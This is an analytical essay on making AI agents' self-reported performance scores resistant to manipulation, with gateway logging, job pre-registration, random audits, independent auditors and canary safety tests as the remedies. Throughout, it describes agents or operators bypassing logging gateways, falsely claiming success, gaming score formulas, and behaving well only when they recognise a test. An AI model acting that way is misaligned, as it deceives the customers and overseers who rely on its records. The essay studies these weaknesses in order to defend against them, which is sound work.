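Advani, Smyth and Sediqin and their colleagues compare agents' claims with independent evidence of what the agents did. But they study single tasks, and none follows a self-recorded score over time to see whether conduct improves as the score rises. The furniture maker can't learn from their results how much of a typical 17.5-point rise would reflect better conduct. To find out, someone would have to collect hauliers' records for many agents before and after their scores changed, including records of jobs that the operators never logged.

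## Ways to make the score harder to manipulate

Such a study would come too late for the furniture maker's next shipment. In the meantime, the company could change who writes Porter's record, when they must write it and who checks it, or it could test Porter directly. None of these remedies stops every kind of manipulation.

### Recording at a gateway

Porter's operator can leave out a booking because nobody else has to know about it. A gateway is a program that every request from an agent to a service has to pass through.

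*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a gateway meant mainly for agents hijacked by an attacker. When an agent proposes an action, such as booking a truck, the gateway checks six conditions, including whether the action is within the agent's permissions, whether it forms a forbidden combination with earlier actions, and whether the gateway can reach the store that holds the evidence. If any check fails, the gateway refuses the action. Otherwise, it records the action before letting it through. Muruaga concludes that the record is complete, because every executed action has evidence.

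That holds only for actions that go through the gateway. If Porter's operator also has the password for the haulier's website, it can log in from another computer and book a truck, and the gateway will have no record of the booking. Muruaga assumes that nobody can compromise the gateway or the evidence store. This is a fair assumption about an outside attacker, but Porter's operator might well run the gateway itself.

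The marketplace could run the gateway and keep the passwords itself. Or the operator could run the gateway on attested hardware, where a chip signs a statement about which program is running, so the marketplace can check that the code hasn't been altered. The marketplace then has to trust the chip's maker, and the operator could still run a second copy of Porter on an ordinary computer. Either arrangement closes the gap only if hauliers refuse bookings made outside the gateway, including by phone.

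Muruaga's gateway writes its entry before the action happens, and the entry has no field for the outcome. The entry would show that Porter booked a truck to Rotterdam but not that the truck came four hours late. The furniture maker would still get a count of bookings, which it needs to treat missing results as failures. The count can be slightly wrong, because a crash between the entry and the booking leaves an entry for a booking that was never made.

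The outcomes have to come from a counterparty, such as the haulier or the customer, and someone has to match them with the bookings. In Zhao's invented email case, an auditor matches the agent's log with a server's list of approvals and the mail gateway's list of deliveries. One email lacks the identifier that links the records, and the server has lost its log for that hour, so the auditor can't decide whether anyone approved it. The haulier would likewise have to store Porter's job number so that its records could be matched with Porter's. In Zhao's case, the agent, server and gateway also all belong to the firm that makes the claim. That may satisfy the firm's own auditor, but an outside customer would want at least one of the records to come from outside the firm.

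Muruaga's experiments show that the gateway blocks forbidden actions well. When he inserted an attacker's commands into the agents' work, attempts to send data out succeeded 75 to 100 percent of the time without the gateway and never with it. But the inserted commands all went through the gateway, so the tests don't measure how often an agent or operator could avoid it. The share of ordinary tasks that agents completed also fell by 8.6 to 13.9 percentage points with the gateway. A gateway that only recorded actions could probably avoid most of that drop, because refusals cause it. But it would still have to refuse bookings whenever the evidence store was down, which would give an operator with a truck waiting a legitimate reason to want to bypass it.

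### Registering a job before its outcome

An operator that records its agent's jobs only after they finish can easily hide a failure. If it has to register each job before the work starts, an unreported failure will show up as a job with no result.

Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, proposes this for AI systems that refuse harmful requests. The system records each request before it begins to judge whether the request is safe. It must later add exactly one outcome, which is a refusal, a generated answer or an error. An auditor can then check that

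requests = refusals + answers + errors

*JARVIS* (2026) describes an agent that builds circuit boards. The agent must write down the goal, the plan, the expected result and the condition for stopping before its software will run an attempt. The possible outcomes include "aborted" and "unverified" as well as success and failure.

Suppose Porter's operator had to register each job's destination, promised time and reporting deadline before the truck left, and any job without a confirmed outcome by the deadline counted as failed. If the operator didn't report Porter's next failure, the score would still fall from 88 to 86.3, so the operator would gain only by reporting the failure as a success.

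An operator can also decline to register a job, but it has to decide before it knows how the job will end. Suppose Porter does 100 jobs, of which 20 look risky. Six of the risky jobs fail, as do 4 of the other 80, so its true success rate is 90 percent. If Porter's operator could hide failures afterwards, it could show 100 percent. If it has to choose beforehand, it could leave out the risky jobs and show 76 successes in 80, or 95 percent, but the 14 risky jobs that succeeded wouldn't count either. Registration becomes less effective as operators get better at predicting failures.

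Kamimura acknowledges that the equation does not detect requests that nobody registered. Its two sides also stay equal if someone deletes a request together with its outcome, so the registrations themselves need a tamper-evident log. In the October 2026 revision, he withdrew a statement that early registration "prevents" selective logging and now claims only that it makes some selective logging detectable.

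The timing of registration also matters, because an operator that can follow its truck on a map could register the job an hour before arrival, when the outcome is nearly certain. A haulier could prevent this by asking for a registration number before it accepts the booking. That would also deal with unregistered jobs, at least for hauliers that take part.

Cancelled jobs are harder to handle. If a cancellation doesn't affect the score, the operator can offer refunds to customers who agree to describe a failed delivery as cancelled. Turning Porter's five failures into cancellations would raise its score from 88 to 97.8. But if a cancellation counts as a failure, a competitor can hurt Porter by placing orders and cancelling them. Publishing the share of cancelled jobs next to the score seems better than either rule, because an unusually high share would at least be visible.

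### What clinical trials show about registration

Medicine has had a similar problem, because researchers and drug companies could publish successful trials and withhold the others. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish a new trial unless its organisers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. A 2007 US law also required the organisers of many trials to report their results, normally within a year of completion.

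In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They found that 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when registration had become usual. Registration required researchers to name the main measure in advance, which probably made it harder to pick a flattering one afterwards. But a comparison over time can't rule out other causes, such as improvements in ordinary treatment that would make it harder for a new drug to do better.

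Registration didn't make everyone report their results. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre looked at 4,209 trials that were due to report under the US law. About 41 percent had reported on time, and 64 percent had reported at all. They could calculate those figures only because the trials were registered, but nobody counted a missing result as evidence that the drug had failed. A scoring formula could automatically count an agent's missing results as evidence of failure, which would make registration more effective for agents than it has been for drugs.

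Researchers registered their trials largely because the journals they wanted to publish in required it. Agents would also need someone to require registration, such as a marketplace that pays only for registered jobs.

### When a false entry is a bad bet

Even with a gateway or a registration, Porter's operator can still report a late delivery as successful. Preventing this requires someone to check outcomes. Checking every delivery may be too expensive, but random audits can be enough if the penalty for false reports is large.

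Let d be the probability that an audit catches a false entry, G what the operator gains if it escapes, and P what it loses if caught. The expected profit from the entry is

(1 − d)G − dP

so the operator has no financial reason to lie if

dP ≥ (1 − d)G

Suppose a false success that gets Porter the smaller deposit is worth €100 to the operator, and that an operator caught lying forfeits its deposit. On a €4,000 shipment, an agent that scores below 90 has a €2,000 deposit, so catching about 4.8 percent of lies is enough to remove the expected profit from lying. An agent that scores 90 or more has a deposit of only €400, so audits have to catch 20 percent. The furniture maker therefore has to audit higher-scoring agents about four times as often, because their deposits are smaller.

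The probability d is the chance that an auditor both picks the entry and notices the lie. If auditors miss half of the lies they look at, they must check twice as many entries to keep d the same. The penalty also works only if the operator can't avoid it. A €10,000 fine won't deter an operator who can abandon the agent's name and lose only a €400 deposit. Auditors sometimes mistake honest entries for lies, so a very large penalty would also scare off honest operators.

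The auditor can't find omitted jobs by checking random entries in Porter's log, so the auditor also has to pick jobs from another list, such as hauliers' bookings, and look for them in the log.

The operator must also be unable to predict which entries the auditor will pick. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) argues that a predictable audit is equivalent to no audit when an agent games its score. Su is discussing a proposed system that gives personal agents more computing power and authority when their checked results are good.

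### How much several checks can promise

Su also offers a limit on gaming when several separate checks, called channels, examine each claim of success. If channel k catches a false claim with probability sₖ, and the channels are independent, a false claim escapes all of them with probability

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

If three channels each catch half of false claims, the product of their miss rates is 0.5³ = 0.125. Su presents this product as an upper limit on the gaming rate, the share of claimed successes that are false.

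The proof doesn't establish that, because it shows only that a false claim goes undetected 12.5 percent of the time, not how often an agent makes one. Suppose Porter fails 800 of 1,000 jobs and claims success in all of them. Then 80 percent of its claims are false. The channels catch 700 of these and miss 100. If the scoring service counts the 700 as failures, 200 real successes and 100 false ones remain, so a third of the accepted successes are false. Both figures are far above 12.5 percent. The limit does hold for undetected false claims as a share of all claims, which is 10 percent here, but a relying party sees only the accepted ones.

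An agent might lie if getting caught only meant missing out on the payment it had tried to get, because it would lose nothing by trying. When the channels catch 87.5 percent of lies, an additional penalty of one seventh of the gain satisfies the deterrence condition, and an operator that cares only about money wouldn't lie at all.

Correlated channels weaken the limit further. Suppose the three checks are the customer's confirmation, the haulier's invoice and a location report. The customer may have copied the arrival time from the haulier's message, and the haulier may have supplied the location, so all three checks could depend on the haulier. If each check misses half of all false claims and the three always succeed or fail together, half of the false claims go undetected instead of an eighth. If they succeed or fail together half of the time and are independent otherwise, the share is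 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.125, or about 31 percent. Su states the independence assumption openly and asks anyone who measures gaming to report where it fails.

### Su's simulation and experiment

Su simulated the whole proposed system on 20 streams of 3,000 tasks each. The gaming rate was 0.333 with a fixed prompt and no incentives, and 0.115 with the full system. The simulated agent is a set of equations with parameters that Su mostly chose, so the result shows how the design would affect an agent that behaves according to those equations. The simulation also doesn't test the product formula, because it gives each false claim only one chance of detection.

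Most of the improvement came from fewer failures, not from greater honesty. Su's gaming rates equal the number of false successes per task, so we can compare them with the number of failures.

| Simulated system | Tasks failed | False successes per 100 tasks | Share of failures reported as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 45.6% | 33.3 | 73% |
| Bonus for verified success, every task checked | 36.8% | 14.8 | 40% |
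| Full system without verification | 19.0% | 13.7 | 72% |
| Full system | 18.9% | 11.5 | 61% |

The full system gave difficult tasks to stronger models and granted the agent the permissions it needed, so the agent had fewer failures to lie about. It lied about a smaller share of its failures under the simpler contract that checked every task. The furniture maker benefits from fewer failures whatever the cause, but they don't make Porter's remaining reports more reliable.

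Su also tested two real language models on 60 short tasks under four sets of conditions, for 240 runs in all. In half of the runs, Su told the model in the prompt that its "bonus and continued employment" depended on demonstrating success, which made no detectable difference. Success on the hardest group of tasks rose from 60 to 100 percent when the more valuable tasks went to the larger model, with more computing time, an outside check and a second attempt. The overall cost was 4.8 times as high.

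Only one of the 240 runs seems to have ended in a false claim of success. That is encouraging, but with so few false claims, the experiment couldn't show whether checks deter lying. Su suggests that false claims may appear in longer work where the agent controls its own reporting, which is Porter's situation.

### Auditors who don't depend on the audited

The pollution experiment in Gujarat provides better evidence about audits. Certain factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor that reported high emissions could lose a customer.

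Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the experiment in 2013. It covered 473 factories, about half of which came under new rules for two years. The researchers assigned auditors to those factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random selection of the measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy as measured by these back-checks.

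Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulate matter, a type of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within a limit. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

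So more honest records led to better conduct, as measured by people the factories didn't pay. Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the back-checks. The regulator could also fine or close factories, so an honest report could have consequences.

For Porter, the equivalent would be a marketplace that assigns auditors, pays them from a levy on all operators and sends someone to repeat part of their work. Repeating the work would be harder than in Gujarat, where an auditor could return to the same chimney a week later. Someone checking whether a truck arrived at four would have to rely on documents and people's memories.

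### Testing the agent with canary prompts

An evaluator can also test the agent directly instead of relying on its record. Stone (2026), in *SwarmScore V2 Canary*, adds such tests to his earlier score. They use canary prompts, which are requests designed to trigger misbehaviour, such as revealing a customer's password. An agent passes if it refuses, fails if it complies and gets half credit if it hedges. Tests are weighted by seriousness, from 0.3 to 1.5. The resulting safety score, from 0 to 100, makes up a tenth of the 1,000-point total.

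Testing becomes compulsory once an operator's agents together reach 25 paid transactions or 50 browser sessions in 90 days, or handle one transaction of at least $5,000. Stone counts by operator to prevent anyone from avoiding the tests by spreading work over many agents, but this works only if the marketplace knows which agents have the same operator. A program that looks for key phrases judges about 80 percent of the answers, and at least three language models vote on the rest.

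The formulas still need work. In Stone's worked example, an agent earns 9.0 weighted points in twelve tests. He divides this by 12.0 and gets a score of 75, which is below the 80 required for the ELITE tier. But the weights of those tests add up to 10.1, so by his own formula the score is 89. Another part of the score is meant to give up to 150 points for complex browser work. Its formula gives nothing below an average of 10 steps per session, 150 points at 10, and 15 more for every further step, with no upper limit. An agent that padded its sessions to an average of 40 steps would get 600 points from this part.

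An agent that fails the safety tests loses its tier, but the financial penalty is small. An agent that complied with every harmful request but got full marks in the other parts would score 900. The marketplace would hold $280 of a $1,000 payment to that agent, compared with $250 for an agent with a perfect score.

In the March 2026 version, Stone described the tests as covert and claimed that they reveal the truth about an agent's safety. The September revision calls them controlled and forbids presenting the result as a general safety certificate. The new wording is more accurate, because in both versions the tests take place in separate sessions that the platform pays for and labels as tests. The revision also requires the vendor, which had permanent control of the prompts in the earlier version, to hand that control to a group of stakeholders.

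An agent that recognises a test can behave well just for that test. Suppose an agent complies with 40 percent of harmful requests when it believes a session is real and with none when it suspects a test. If it recognises three tests in four, it fails only 10 percent of all tests. Its safety score would be about 90, but it would misbehave four times as often in real sessions as in tests.

Some language models can often tell an evaluation from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The study didn't measure whether models behaved differently when they recognized an evaluation, and newer models may be better at recognizing one.

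Stone tries to make the tests realistic by placing several turns of ordinary conversation before each prompt and applying the usual time limits. Each month the platform retires the most-used tenth of the prompts and adds 10 to 15 new ones. But operators can read the prompts their agents receive. Stone's sample certificate mentions 52 known attacks and 18 tests in 90 days. If the platform drew the tests evenly from a fixed list of 52, an operator with ten agents would see about 97 percent of the list in that time. Monthly changes would slow this down, though new variants of old prompts may still look familiar.

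Hiding tests in real customers' sessions would make the tests harder to recognise. Stone plans to make this optional for operators, but operators that expect to fail have no reason to choose it. It also puts customers at risk, since an agent may fail a hidden test in the middle of a paid job.

Stone treats the link between test results and real conduct as an assumption that still needs testing. He plans to compare safety scores with incidents after 90 days and to review all the prompts if the scores explain less than 30 percent of the variation in incidents. Even a score that met this target could leave up to 70 percent of the variation unexplained. Canary prompts test whether an agent refuses harmful requests, so the furniture maker would learn nothing from them about late trucks.

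### Whether to keep the formula secret

SwarmScore V2 combines a public formula with secret prompts and judges. Stone advertised the first version's formula as "publicly auditable", so some people would see V2's secrecy as a step back.

Besides slowing manipulation, a secret formula may change how an operator divides its effort. In 2018, Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer studied a related case in which a worker can shift effort between two tasks but doesn't know which will count for more in the reward. The uncertainty led the worker to divide effort more evenly, but it also made the worker's pay riskier. Similar uncertainty might stop Porter's operator from neglecting insurance checks if the operator believed they might count.

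Some operators can still learn a secret scoring formula. An operator with fifty agents can vary one habit at a time and watch which scores change, while an operator with one agent can't. Employees of the scoring service know the formula and may leave to work for an operator. Secrecy also hurts honest operators, who can't tell which improvements would raise their scores or show that the service has made a mistake.

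Because Stone published his formulas, anyone can find the errors in his draft, and he can correct them before a marketplace relies on them. Until he does, operators can also learn from the formulas that they can manipulate the score by adding browser steps.

It seems best to publish the arithmetic and keep secret only what the service replaces regularly, such as test prompts and the choice of entries to audit. If a prompt leaks, the service can write another. To show that it didn't choose its tests to favor anyone, the service could publish a hash of the prompt list in advance and the list itself after retiring the prompts. A relying party still couldn't recompute a V2 safety score from the agents' answers without knowing the judges. It could only check that the service had added up the verdicts correctly.

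### One number or a profile

The furniture maker can't tell from a score of 88 which jobs it covers or who reported them. Zhao argues that making a claim about an agent checkable requires stating the policy, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them. By that standard, an auditor couldn't yet test the claim "Porter scores 88".

A profile would report each result separately and state what it covers. The example below uses Porter's true summer results, but its other details are invented.

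| Question | Result | Who recorded it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did deliveries on easy routes succeed? | 161 of 175 | Hauliers | Bookings with other hauliers |
| Did deliveries on hard routes succeed? | 28 of 50 | Hauliers | Bookings with other hauliers |
| Did Porter refuse harmful requests? | 17 of 18 | The marketplace, in tests | Requests unlike the tests |
| Did Porter check the hauliers' insurance? | Unknown | Nobody | Every job |

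A single score would leave out the last row, although that row may matter most after a crash. An average would also hide the difference between the first two rows. A profile could also state coverage, as Nian and colleagues define it, separately from how much detail each entry contains. Suppose customers had registered all 225 of Porter's summer jobs and the operator's log contained outcomes for 216, of which 189 were successes. If those outcomes are correct, the true success rate is between 84 percent, if the other nine jobs all failed, and 88 percent, if they all succeeded. The profile could print that range instead of 87.5 percent, the success rate among the logged outcomes.

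The reasons to use a single score are mostly practical. A program that must rank 300 agents in a second will compute its own score from their profiles if nobody supplies one, and a small buyer, such as a furniture maker, may choose the weights less carefully than a specialist would. A single score also puts agents with different strengths on a common scale, whereas a long profile lets each operator draw attention to the measure on which its agent does best.

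Operators can also manipulate a profile by choosing what it covers. In Zhao's example, a firm's statement that a person approves every external email is narrowed to a testable claim about emails with attachments in March. The narrower claim is fairer to an auditor, but an operator could narrow its claims in the same way to report only on routes where its agent does well. To prevent this, the marketplace would have to require the same rows in every profile and print "unknown" where an operator has no evidence.

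If relying parties each weigh the rows differently, an operator has no single threshold to aim at. This would help less if most relying parties accepted the marketplace's default weights, so the marketplace could choose not to publish a score of its own. *The Agent Record* similarly bars registries from turning attestations into a single number.

The two forms can be combined if the marketplace publishes the profile and each relying party then uses it to compute a score for the job at hand. Under Porter's formula, its easy routes score 91.5 and its hard routes score 55.8. The furniture maker could then ask for a deposit of a tenth of the shipment's value on a motorway route and half on a route with customs and a ferry.
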